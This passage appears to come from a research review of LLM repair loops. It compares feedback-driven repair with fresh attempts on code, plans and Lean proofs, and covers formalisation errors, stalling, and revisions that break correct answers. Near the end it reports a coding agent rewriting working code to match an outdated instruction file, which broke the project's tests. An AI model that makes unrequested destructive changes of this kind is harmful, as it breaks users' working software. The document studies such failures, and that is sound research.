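A person who knows what the request meant can supply any missing condition. Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) used this approach in an early system where a language model wrote planning actions from descriptions. Programs checked syntax and types, but according to Smirnov and colleagues, the designers concluded that errors of meaning required a human in the loop. Smirnov and colleagues conclude the same about their own system. In the cases they sampled, correcting the generated files took a few minutes, compared with hours to write them from scratch.

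Experts don't always write faithful formal statements either. When Chen and colleagues built ConsistencyCheck, they found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. These are error rates for writing formal mathematics, not for correcting a draft.

When a human-written version of a statement exists, Lean can help compare it with the model's. In a test of 91 Sage statements that had passed the outside judge, a language model tried to prove each one equivalent to the human version, and Lean checked the proofs. The proofs established equivalence for 70 pairs. In eight others, the human version was faulty or unfinished, and in one, the only clear error was Sage's. The remaining 12 pairs were inconclusive. This comparison can expose an omission in either version, but not one that both share.

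The table below summarises the remedies. The error rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Remedy | Source of knowledge | Omissions it can expose | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability check | Assumption that the description is consistent | Almost none in classical logic | 2% to 31% of the translations that passed gave a wrong answer |
| Reachability analysis | Assumption that the goal is reachable and the listed actions are needed | Missing add effects and initial facts, and some missing preconditions and delete effects | Not measured |
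| Valid plans | Someone who knows plans that work | Missing add effects | 81% of GPT-5-mini's final domains were imperfect |
| Landmarks | Someone who knows which steps are unavoidable | Missing preconditions and delete effects that let a plan skip a step | 78% of GPT-5-mini's final domains were imperfect |
| Valid and invalid plans in the prompt | Someone who knows what should work and what should fail | Missing preconditions and effects | The repairs that passed most tests still failed 8% |
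| Known property of the answer | The type of problem, such as a puzzle with one solution | Conditions whose absence changes that property | Not measured |
| Comparison of two versions | A model's reading of the request | Conditions lost during revision | With GPT-4 on FOLIO, 14% of the translations that ran gave a wrong answer |
| Semantic rater | A model's reading of the request | Any, if the model notices it | Sage's rater accepted about 8% or 24% of unfaithful statements, depending on the test set |
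| Back-translation | The request, compared with a plain-language version of the formal text | Any that the translation makes visible | Not measured |
| Human correction | A person's understanding of the request | Any, if the person notices it | Not measured for correction; 16.4% and 38.5% of human-written statements in two collections had errors |

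## Is repairing a failed attempt better than starting again?

Every repair loop uses extra model calls that could instead be used for fresh attempts. The loop gives the model another try as well as feedback, and another try raises the success rate even without feedback. Most of the studies above, including the one on equivalence proofs, compared a loop with a single attempt, so their results can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra tries.

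In Verma (2026), *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a small code model solved more programming tasks by starting again than by repairing failed attempts. It solved 56.6% of the tasks in one attempt, 68.8% with up to eight rounds of repair from test output, and 74.9% with up to eight fresh attempts. Comparing repair only with the single attempt would make the 12.2-point gain look like an effect of feedback.

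A fair test of repair needs three controls:

- Fresh attempts at equal cost show whether repair is worth its budget. Cost can mean the number of attempts, the tokens the model generates, or all the tokens it processes.
- The failed attempt without its diagnostic shows what the model gains or loses by seeing its own mistake.
- A placebo, meaning an empty or wrong diagnostic of similar length and form, shows whether the content of the real one matters. Without a placebo, a gain might come from the extra text or the changed wording.

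### Repair and fresh attempts at an equal budget

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of repair with fresh attempts in which both approaches were allowed the same number of programs. They tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder collection. For each problem, the model wrote one or more programs, which the researchers ran against the full set of tests. When a program failed, the model received the error message or failing input, explained the fault and wrote a repair. Both first programs and repairs counted towards the total for the repair approach.

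Repairing a failed program sometimes worked better than generating new ones, but the gains were small. At the best settings, GPT-4's success rate on APPS was 8% higher in relative terms with repair than with new programs, and Code Llama's on HumanEval was 10% higher. GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% on HumanEval, where its success rate was already close to the maximum. On APPS it gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. At small sampling budgets, generating new programs often worked as well as repair or better.

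The balance between first programs and repairs also mattered. GPT-4 did 5% better with ten first programs and one repair of each than with 20 fresh programs. It did 3% worse with two first programs and ten repairs of each than with 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one close enough to correct to repair.

They also found that the quality of GPT-4's explanations limited repair. Sixteen people with programming experience explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. Replacing GPT-4's own explanations with theirs raised the pass rate of its repairs from 33.3% to 52.6% overall, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems. GPT-4's explanations were plainly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in 7 of 80. The tests had already exposed the failures, so people helped mainly by identifying the causes.

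When a stronger model explained the errors, weaker models also did better by repairing their programs than by starting again, at every budget. But that comparison leaves out the stronger model's higher price, and it doesn't test whether having the stronger model write the program would work better.

### Placebo diagnostics for small code models

Verma tested three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. The smallest was the model in the opening example. After a failure, each model received one of four prompts. The first was the original task again. The second added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, which served as the placebo. The third replaced the notice with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The fourth also told the model to diagnose the fault in prose before rewriting the program.

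| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | The same, with written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Real test output never led to significantly better scores than the bare notice. The two smaller models scored six to seven points lower when they saw the failed program with only the notice than when they made fresh attempts. For the largest model, the differences could be due to chance. Fresh attempts also used the fewest generated tokens at every model size. If anything, the design favoured feedback, because the failing inputs in the prompt came from the same tests that determined the score.

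Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its own program makes small edits to it instead of trying another approach. When the model could see the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. In a separate test, adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt made no detectable difference, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the loss.

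The loss was smaller for better models. Across six configurations from two model families, it ranged from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20.1% of the tasks on its first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 70.9%. This is partly because better models have fewer failures to retry. But the loss also shrank as a share of the tasks that failed at first. It was 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for the next and 7% for the best. Verma's trend suggests that the loss would disappear for models slightly better than the best one tested, but the study included no such models.

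*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found that the content of a diagnostic can matter, even for models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment used 290 model-task pairs for which all eight earlier programs had failed. Each condition allowed four more attempts.

| Added to the task after a failure | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
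| Failed program and generic requirements | 11 |
| Failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |

The generic requirements were a placebo with the same layout and number of bullet points as the failed tests. The real tests led to 15 more solutions than the placebo, but this only made up for the harm of showing the program, so the total was the same as for fresh attempts. Each method solved 20 pairs that the other did not. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, the placebo did slightly better than the real tests, but with too few successes to draw a conclusion.

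İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, then tested whether patterns learned from many errors would help more than feedback on one. On 40 difficult pairs, prompts with learned error patterns produced 10 programs that passed the visible tests, while placebo prompts produced 12. İşcan also trained adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. An adapter trained on real errors solved 8 pairs, one trained on errors assigned to the wrong tasks solved 10, and the model with no adapter solved 8. These numbers are too small to show that the methods are equally good, but they provide no evidence that the error content helped.

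### One repair step in Lean

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, applied these controls to Lean proofs. They gave 167 difficult miniF2F problems to Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, and 137 of the same problems to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized in proofs. Each problem came with one failed proof, held fixed, and its compiler error. For each problem and type of prompt, the model wrote four new proofs independently, and the problem counted as solved if Lean accepted any of them.

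The prompt for plain retrying contained the theorem and the line "Produce a correct, complete proof." The other prompts in the table kept this line and added a notice that an earlier attempt had failed.

| Added to the plain prompt | Qwen, out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retrying) | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Notice, failed proof | 18 | 14 |
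| Notice, failed proof, its error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof, another problem's error | 26 | 16 |
| Notice, failed proof, matched wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| Notice, correct error | 41 | 30 |
| Notice, another problem's error | 39 | 32 |
| Notice, matched wrong error | 47 | 32 |
| Notice, another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Adding the correct error message to a prompt that contained its failed proof helped Qwen solve 22 more problems. A wrong message, taken from another problem but of the same general type and similar length, helped much less, so Qwen was using the content of the message. Without the failed proof in the prompt, the correct message had no clear advantage over a wrong one.

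Its own failed proof also harmed DeepSeek-Prover, but adding the error did not reduce the harm. Neither model did better with the proof and error than with plain retrying. The five-problem difference for Qwen could be due to chance, but the 22-problem difference for DeepSeek-Prover is too large for that. A failed proof of a different theorem did not clearly harm either model, so the harm came from the model's own attempt at the same theorem.

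Qwen's results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Without the line asking for a correct, complete proof, it solved only 15 problems. With that line and a sentence of random words, it solved between 42 and 49, depending on the words. Small differences in results between feedback prompts are therefore weak evidence that one kind of feedback works better than another.

Most of Qwen's recovery came from fixing proofs that used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language that the current checker rejects. Fifty of its failed proofs had this mistake.

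| Type of failed proof | Plain retrying | Notice, failed proof | Notice, failed proof, its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 3 syntax (50 problems) | 31 | 8 | 25 |
| Other (117 problems) | 14 | 10 | 15 |

Showing Qwen a Lean 3 proof led it to write more Lean 3, and showing it the compiler error countered this. Such repairs correct the form of a proof, much as the compiler's messages helped GPT-5 write valid Idris. On the other 117 problems, showing the error led to five more solutions, which could be due to chance. The total was about the same as for plain retrying.

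DeepSeek-Prover may have had a related problem, which is outdated knowledge of Lean's mathematics library. The error messages for 18 of its failed proofs named items that existed in an older version of the library but had since been renamed. An "unknown identifier" message doesn't give the new name, so this may partly explain the model's poor response to errors.

### Copying the failed proof

Lean normally rejects an exact copy of a proof it has already rejected, so a copy wastes an attempt. When the prompt showed the model's own failed proof without an error, Qwen copied the proof exactly in 16.6% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the prompt showed another theorem's failed proof instead, Qwen reproduced its own earlier proof in only 0.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 1.6%.

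Exact copying doesn't explain the whole drop in success. The published counts imply that, after seeing their own failed proof, Qwen succeeded in about 6% of the attempts that were not exact copies and DeepSeek-Prover in about 12%. With only the failure notice, Qwen succeeded in 12% of all attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 17%. Many of the new proofs were still close to the old ones, which may explain the lower rates, but Li and Li did not establish that copying causes the drop.

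Giving Qwen the correct error reduced its exact copying to 11.4%, while wrong errors raised it to between 20% and 24%. The correct error did not reduce near-copying, so Qwen seems to have changed some proof steps in response but kept most of the old proof.

### Up to 64 attempts

In a second experiment, Li and Li let the history build up as each model worked. They used 11 problems per model and ran each condition ten times per problem, with up to 64 attempts per run. The prompt included only the most recent failed proofs and their errors, typically about seven for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover.

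| History in the prompt | Qwen, solved by attempt 64 | DeepSeek-Prover, solved by attempt 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh attempts) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and their errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and matched wrong errors | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Matched wrong errors only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

As before, the errors helped Qwen when its input included its failed proofs, but did not help DeepSeek-Prover. Qwen's repairs scored 18 points below fresh attempts, but with so few problems this shortfall is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 42 points to a gain of 5. DeepSeek-Prover's shortfall of 51 points is clear.

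After four attempts, Qwen's repair loop had succeeded in 25% of runs, compared with 24% for fresh attempts. After 16, fresh attempts were ahead, with 46% to the loop's 36%. By then the loop was producing little that was new. Over the whole experiment, 66% of Qwen's attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof when the prompt included both proofs and errors, compared with almost none when it included only errors.

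Comparing the two methods at an equal number of attempts favors repair, because its prompts are much longer. A Qwen repair attempt with proofs and errors in the prompt used about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With a budget of 200,000 total tokens per run, repair trailed fresh attempts by 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover, although Qwen's difference could be due to chance according to one of two statistical tests.

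Repair compares better with starting again when only generated tokens are counted, because Qwen's repairs were shorter than its fresh proofs. By that measure, the two methods performed equally well for Qwen at 20,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-Prover's repair loop still trailed starting again by 28 points at 5,000 tokens.

### The value of written reflections

Li and Li also tested Reflexion's written notes. Qwen wrote a critique of three to five sentences from the theorem, the failed proof and the compiler error, and the next prompt contained the critique but not the proof or the error. Qwen solved 42 problems this way, compared with 45 by plain retrying. Without the line asking for a complete proof, it solved 41 using critiques.

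The reflection notes did affect what Qwen wrote. On problems where the compiler had reported an unknown name, that name reappeared in 10% of attempts made with a note and 25% of attempts made with only the error message. But avoiding the reported mistake did not lead to more solved problems than plain retrying, and each note required an extra call to the model.

Verma's written diagnoses had a similar effect. They made near-identical retries about a third less common, but the smallest model's solve rate was still six points lower than with fresh attempts, and it generated 5.5 times as many tokens. The largest model's solve rate was 0.8 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and it generated 2.5 times as many tokens.

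Neither result suggests that a written note is worth the extra computation. However, Li and Li tested only one note per problem, whereas a Reflexion agent can collect several over successive trials.

### Models that reason before answering

Li and Li turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested models with that ability, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. On competition mathematics and programming, independent attempts generally did better than the same number of successive revisions. In programming, this held even when the model received the errors from running its previous program.

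Part of the gap arose because the independent method could use tests to choose the best of several programs, while the revision method returned its last one. Choosing among the revisions with tests narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Prompt length was not the main cause either, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy.

The models thought less when they could see earlier answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking fell below 2,000 tokens on average when the prompt included all its earlier solutions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same test and submitted the same program in three of eight rounds. Gu and colleagues conclude that reduced exploration is a main cause of the gap. But their comparison equalizes the number of answers rather than tokens, so part of the gap may come from the models spending less computation on each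 revision.

The railway puzzle experiment described earlier is the only evidence here that compares repair with fresh attempts in a late-2026 model using the same number of tokens. GPT-6.1 Terra did about as well with either method.

### How a useful diagnostic can fail to make repair worthwhile

Let *R* be the success rate with fresh attempts, *A* the rate when the prompt shows the failed attempt, and *D* the rate when it also includes the diagnostic. The advantage of repair is then

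*D* − *R* = (*A* − *R*) + (*D* − *A*).

The first term is the effect of seeing the failed attempt, and the second is the additional effect of the diagnostic. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Test | Effect of the failed attempt | Effect of the diagnostic | Repair against fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, 1.5 billion | −6.1 | 0.0 | −6.1 |
| Verma, 3 billion | −6.9 | +2.6 | −4.2 |
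| Verma, 7 billion | −1.9 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| İşcan, failed tests | −6.2 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| Li and Li, Qwen | −16.2 | +13.2 | −3.0 |
| Li and Li, DeepSeek-Prover | −14.6 | −1.5 | −16.1 |

The first effect includes any harm from telling the model that it failed, which was considerable for Qwen. In these tests, the diagnostic at most offset that harm. A study that starts with the failed attempt in the prompt measures only *D* − *A* and may correctly find that diagnostics are valuable, while one that compares repair with fresh attempts measures *D* − *R* and may correctly find no benefit.

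The results also suggest leaving the failed attempt out of the prompt, as Li and Li recommend for proofs. It is less clear whether to keep the diagnostic, since correct error messages did no better than wrong ones when the models couldn't see the proof. For İşcan's small code models, removing the program while keeping the failed tests lowered the number of solved pairs from 26 to 15, so the recommendation may not extend to code.

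### When repair should win

Repair has a theoretical advantage when an answer is long and nearly right, because a fresh attempt throws away the correct parts. Suppose a program has 100 parts and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently. A fresh attempt is fully correct about once in 38,000 tries. If a checker identifies every wrong part and the model rewrites only those, the program is fully correct 37% of the time after one round of repair and 90% after two.

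With only five parts, the advantage is much smaller. One round of repair succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 83% for two fresh attempts. On short answers, even moderate harm from seeing the failed attempt could cancel that advantage. The calculation assumes that the parts don't interact, but in the railway puzzles a change to one route often broke another.

Some results fit this reasoning. In 109 pairs in İşcan's experiment, the best earlier program passed at least a third of the visible tests. Showing the model that program and its failed tests solved 10 more of these pairs than fresh attempts did. On the 159 pairs where no earlier program passed any visible test, it solved eight fewer. However, İşcan divided the pairs this way after seeing the data, and in follow-up experiments on the nearly correct programs, the most promising kinds of feedback only tied with a placebo.

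Olausson and colleagues found larger gains on harder problems, where GPT-3.5 did up to 34% better when it repaired programs than when it wrote new ones. Among the planning tests, the strongest evidence for repair is still Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld result, in which repair with feedback naming the first error beat 25 fresh attempts.

Most of these tasks involve short programs, plans or proofs that a model can rewrite whole in one reply, so they are a poor test of repair on a large software project or a long proof. Li and Li cite a 2026 study by Requena and colleagues in which repeatedly refining Lean proofs cost less and needed fewer samples than repeated single attempts. That system also used frontier models, searched the mathematics library and managed what stayed in the prompt, so its advantage may not come from the checker's feedback alone.

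## Why do repair loops stall or break correct work?

A repair loop can stall, leaving the same errors in place round after round, or it can break an answer that was already correct. Models can stall by copying failed attempts, as they did in the Lean experiments, but they also stall after receiving accurate guidance on what to change.

### Ten rounds of feedback from a model that knows the answer

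In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models improve with nearly ideal feedback. The solvers were three open Meta models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multi-subject exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16.

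When a solver gave a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared it with the correct one, and with a worked solution if the dataset had one. It then wrote feedback on which step was wrong and how to proceed. A filter masked the final answer if the feedback contained it. The solver tried again with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its prompt, for up to ten rounds. The loop could stall, but it couldn't break a correct answer because it stopped at the first one.

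Jiang and colleagues compared each solver with a target, the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Solvers improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best solvers ended 15% to 25% below it on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude got nearly all the ordinary multiplications right, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy on multiplication in base 16.

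Detailed feedback helped much more than a bare notice that the answer was wrong. The table gives the difference in final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

With detailed feedback, Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. Its GPQA score with the bare notice was therefore about 86%. That is surprisingly low because each question has four options, so a solver that crossed off every rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to one or two options on the multiple-choice exams after learning that they were wrong.

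Another model, o4-mini, read the transcripts from the two versions of Claude on four of the tasks to find out why problems remained unsolved. It attributed 63% to 100% of the failures, depending on the task and version, to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of these classifications in a sample.

The paper's name for its first category, "feedback resistance", may be too strong, because the category includes solvers that tried and failed to follow the guidance. An error in the answer key can also look like resistance. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-4-Scout was asked which crop began the Green Revolution and kept answering "wheat", citing Norman Borlaug's work. The dataset has a different answer, but wheat is at least defensible.

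### What predicts resistance

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes of resistance to correction. Familiarity with the subject did not explain it, since answers about popular Wikipedia topics were neither easier nor harder to correct. The number of reasoning steps did not explain it either, because Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The three Llama models failed on mostly different questions, so a fixed set of difficult questions wasn't responsible.

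Confidence is the exception. An early abstract listed overconfidence among the causes ruled out, but the published version by Jiang and colleagues reports that confident answers resist correction. The result depends on how one measures confidence. The average probability a model assigned to the words of its answer was a poor predictor of improvement. A better one was semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers vary. The researchers sampled 50 answers after the feedback, grouped identical ones, and computed

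*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*th distinct answer. If all 50 agree, *H* is zero. The share of wrong answers that feedback fixed rose from nearly zero at low entropy to between 40% and 80% at high entropy. This describes the stall more than it explains it, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback is already stuck.

Asking a solver about the feedback doesn't help predict whether the solver will resist it. More than 95% of the time, solvers said they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time, they said they would update their beliefs. Raising the randomness of sampling in each round made little difference. Discarding answers the solver had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

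All this feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, a language model rather than a symbolic checker. It could explain how to reach the answer, which a checker's diagnostic rarely does, but it could also be wrong. On a question about a fire insurance policy, for example, it repeatedly steered the solver away from the correct option. The experiment shows that precise and mostly accurate advice may not be enough to repair an answer, but its figures don't directly apply to compilers or plan validators.

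### When a revision nearly always succeeds

A more recent experiment had very different results. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 500 answers by OpenAI's o3 to difficult questions, mostly on software, mathematics and logic. They had a model write four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one reversed a logical condition, one swapped one name for another, and one removed an essential detail. In the paper's example of a removed detail, a command to delete inactive users from a database becomes a command to delete all users.

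Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer once. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the revision had fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from smaller samples. For omissions, the larger model succeeded 94.9% of the time when told how to fix the error and 85.0% without feedback.

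These errors were much easier to repair than those in *Feedback Friction*. Each was a small change to an answer that a strong model had written, so the rest of the reasoning was normally sound, and Gemini fixed most of them unaided. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* had to correct their own reasoning, and by the tenth round the only problems left were those that nine corrections hadn't fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used an easier criterion, since they checked whether one known fault was gone, while *Feedback Friction* checked whether the final answer to a hard problem was right. The two results are compatible if models can usually make a local correction when someone describes it, but often can't rebuild an argument from a description of what is wrong.

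Results on real conversations are consistent with this but less reliable. Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89% with the users' own feedback. But the judge and the human annotators agreed only weakly on these cases. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

### Stalling with a compiler

Loops with a real checker can stall too. *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (2026) describes small models that translated app interfaces for Huawei's operating system and used compiler errors to repair them. The number of errors fixed per round fell from 370 to 31. By the end, 91% of the errors in each round had carried over from the previous one, and in half of the rounds the model resubmitted identical code. Extending the loop from five rounds to ten repaired only 3 of 80 failing files in one group and 1 of 94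 in another.

The first round fixed errors that needed no knowledge of the new system, such as a duplicate declaration that the model could delete once the compiler reported it. The rest required facts about the interface framework that the model didn't know and the compiler didn't supply. More rounds can't solve that problem, but documentation might, as the manuals did for GPT-5 in Idris.

*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that debugging usually becomes much less effective after the third attempt. Some decline would occur even if the model used feedback equally well in every round, because the easy problems leave the loop first. Suppose a loop starts with 100 faulty programs, and the model has a 50% chance per round of fixing each of 50 programs and no chance of fixing the others. On average, it fixes 25% of the remaining programs in the first round, 17% in the second and 10% in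 the third. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model is getting worse, and the model resubmitting the same program is better evidence that the loop is stuck.

Some loops don't stall. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), a model used a checker's feedback to correct its rewrites of 19 programs. All 19 succeeded within nine rounds, after 5.3 on average, and none alternated between errors. Most of the errors broke the compiler's formal rules in code whose meaning was correct, so this is another case of repairing form rather than logic.

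### When another revision lowers accuracy

A loop can also make correct answers worse. Let α be the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. (The earlier formulas for an unreliable critic used the same letters for mistaken verdicts.) If a share *q* of the answers is correct, the earlier revision formula gives the change in that share as (1 − *q*)α − *q*β. It is negative when *q*(α + β) is greater than α, or in other words when

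*q* > α / (α + β).

Above this threshold, another round of revising every answer lowers the expected number of correct answers. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured both rates. For each of 27 short Python tasks, they chose one wrong program and one correct program, used the same two in every run, and had Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters revise each program once. The prompt let the models return a program unchanged. A program counted as correct only if it passed three sets of tests, two of which the models never saw. With five runs per task, every count in the table is out of 135.

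| Feedback | 7B: fixed | 7B: broken | 7B: threshold | 14B: fixed | 14B: broken | 14B: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current test report | 113 | 5 | 0.958 | 120 | 4 | 0.968 |
| Current pass or fail | 105 | 0 | 1 | 115 | 4 | 0.966 |
| None | 97 | 0 | 1 | 126 | 10 | 0.926 |
| Neutral text of equal length | 105 | 2 | 0.981 | 119 | 17 | 0.875 |
| Report on the wrong program | – | 12 | – | – | 34 | – |

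For the 14B model with current test reports, the rate at which a revision fixes incorrect programs (α) is 120/135, or 0.889, and the rate at which it breaks correct ones (β) is 4/135, or 0.030. Another revision should therefore lower the share of correct programs once that share exceeds α / (α + β), or about 0.968. It should raise the share by about six points if 90% of the programs are already correct, but lower it by about one point if 98% are.

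*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) proves that if the chance of fixing a wrong answer (α) and the chance of breaking a correct one (β) stay constant for a question, the chance of a correct answer converges to α/(α + β) over repeated revisions. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that limit by 1 − α − β, which is 0.081 for the 14B model, so most of the change comes in the first round.

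In practice, the rates don't stay constant. Gao and colleagues also made the 7B model revise each of 30 wrong programs three times, even if an earlier revision had succeeded.

| Feedback | Correct after 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current test report | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Current pass or fail | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Report on the previous version | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
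| None | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

Current test reports produced the most correct programs in the first round and the largest loss in the second. Based on the rates in the previous table, this model's share of correct programs should have risen to about 94%. The published percentages imply that the second revision instead fixed only 4 of the 27 programs that were still wrong and broke 26 of the 123 that were correct. At those rates, the threshold is about 41%, far below the 82% that were correct before that revision.

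The drop in α is expected once the easy programs are fixed, so further revision becomes both less useful and riskier as the loop stalls. The higher β is harder to explain. The two experiments started from different programs, and the single-revision test gave the model an explicit option to change nothing.

Different combinations of the two rates can also produce the same change in accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4. After one unaided revision, the model's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183. The revision fixed between zero and nine wrong answers, so it must have broken between 8 and 17 correct ones. When the loop used the answer key to decide when to stop, it could not break any correct answers, so the rise from 191 to 195 means that it fixed exactly four wrong ones.

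### Stopping when the checker accepts

A sound and complete checker keeps the loop from breaking correct work, just as the answer key does, as long as the loop stops at the first version the checker accepts. In Gao and colleagues' runs with current test reports, 85.3% of the programs were correct after at least one of the three revisions, but only 69.3% were correct at the end. Stopping at the first correct version would have returned the full 85.3%.

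Gao and colleagues compared stopping rules on all 900 of their recorded runs, including those with old or misleading feedback. Each rule returned the first version that met its condition, or nothing if none did. The "extra tests" below are one of the two test sets that the model never saw.

| The loop stops when | Runs that returned a program | Wrong, among those returned | Correct program returned, all runs |
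|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares it finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| The model declares it finished and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| A 14B model approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| The extra tests pass | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |
| A 14B model approves, the extra tests pass and the last feedback was current | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

Running tests reduced false acceptances and increased the number of correct programs returned, because the loop kept going when the model would have stopped too early. The observed false acceptance rate was 0%, but with only 30 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. The result is also limited because the extra tests came from the same benchmark as the hidden tests that determined correctness.

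The last rule achieved only 38.4%, mostly because of the experiment's design. It requires feedback on the current version, which only three of the six feedback conditions supplied, so half of the runs could never satisfy it. Without that requirement, the same rule achieved 76.9%, twice as much. A loop that reruns its tests after every change would always have a current report and would avoid this loss.

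### Reports on an earlier version

In the single-revision experiment, the 14B model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when it received an error report from the wrong version, compared with 4 of 135 when it received a current report. The difference is 22.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 37.0).

One task concerned a cipher that moves each letter four places along the alphabet. The wrong program moved each letter 12 places. The old report listed real inputs and their correct outputs, but the failures it described came from the wrong program. In all five runs, the 7B model responded by changing the correct program's 4 back to 12. The 14B model didn't make this mistake, but it broke programs in 12 of the 27 tasks.

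The 14B model also broke 17 correct programs when given neutral text of the same length as the old report, so the report's content did not cause all of the damage. The difference between this and the 34 programs broken with the old report was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model changed the code in about 80% of runs with either kind of text, compared with 47% when a current report showed that the program passed. The current report seems to have helped partly by indicating that no change was needed.

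Outdated instructions can cause similar damage in larger projects. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Codex CLI rewrote no working code when one sentence was added to make it follow the existing code. Anthropic's Claude Code didn't rewrite existing code with or without that sentence.

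Gao and colleagues address this by attaching to each report a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact program and test suite that produced the report. If the hash doesn't match the current program, the loop discards the report and runs the tests again. When they applied this rule to the recorded runs, it caught all 12 of the 7B model's failures with old reports and all 34 of the 14B model's.

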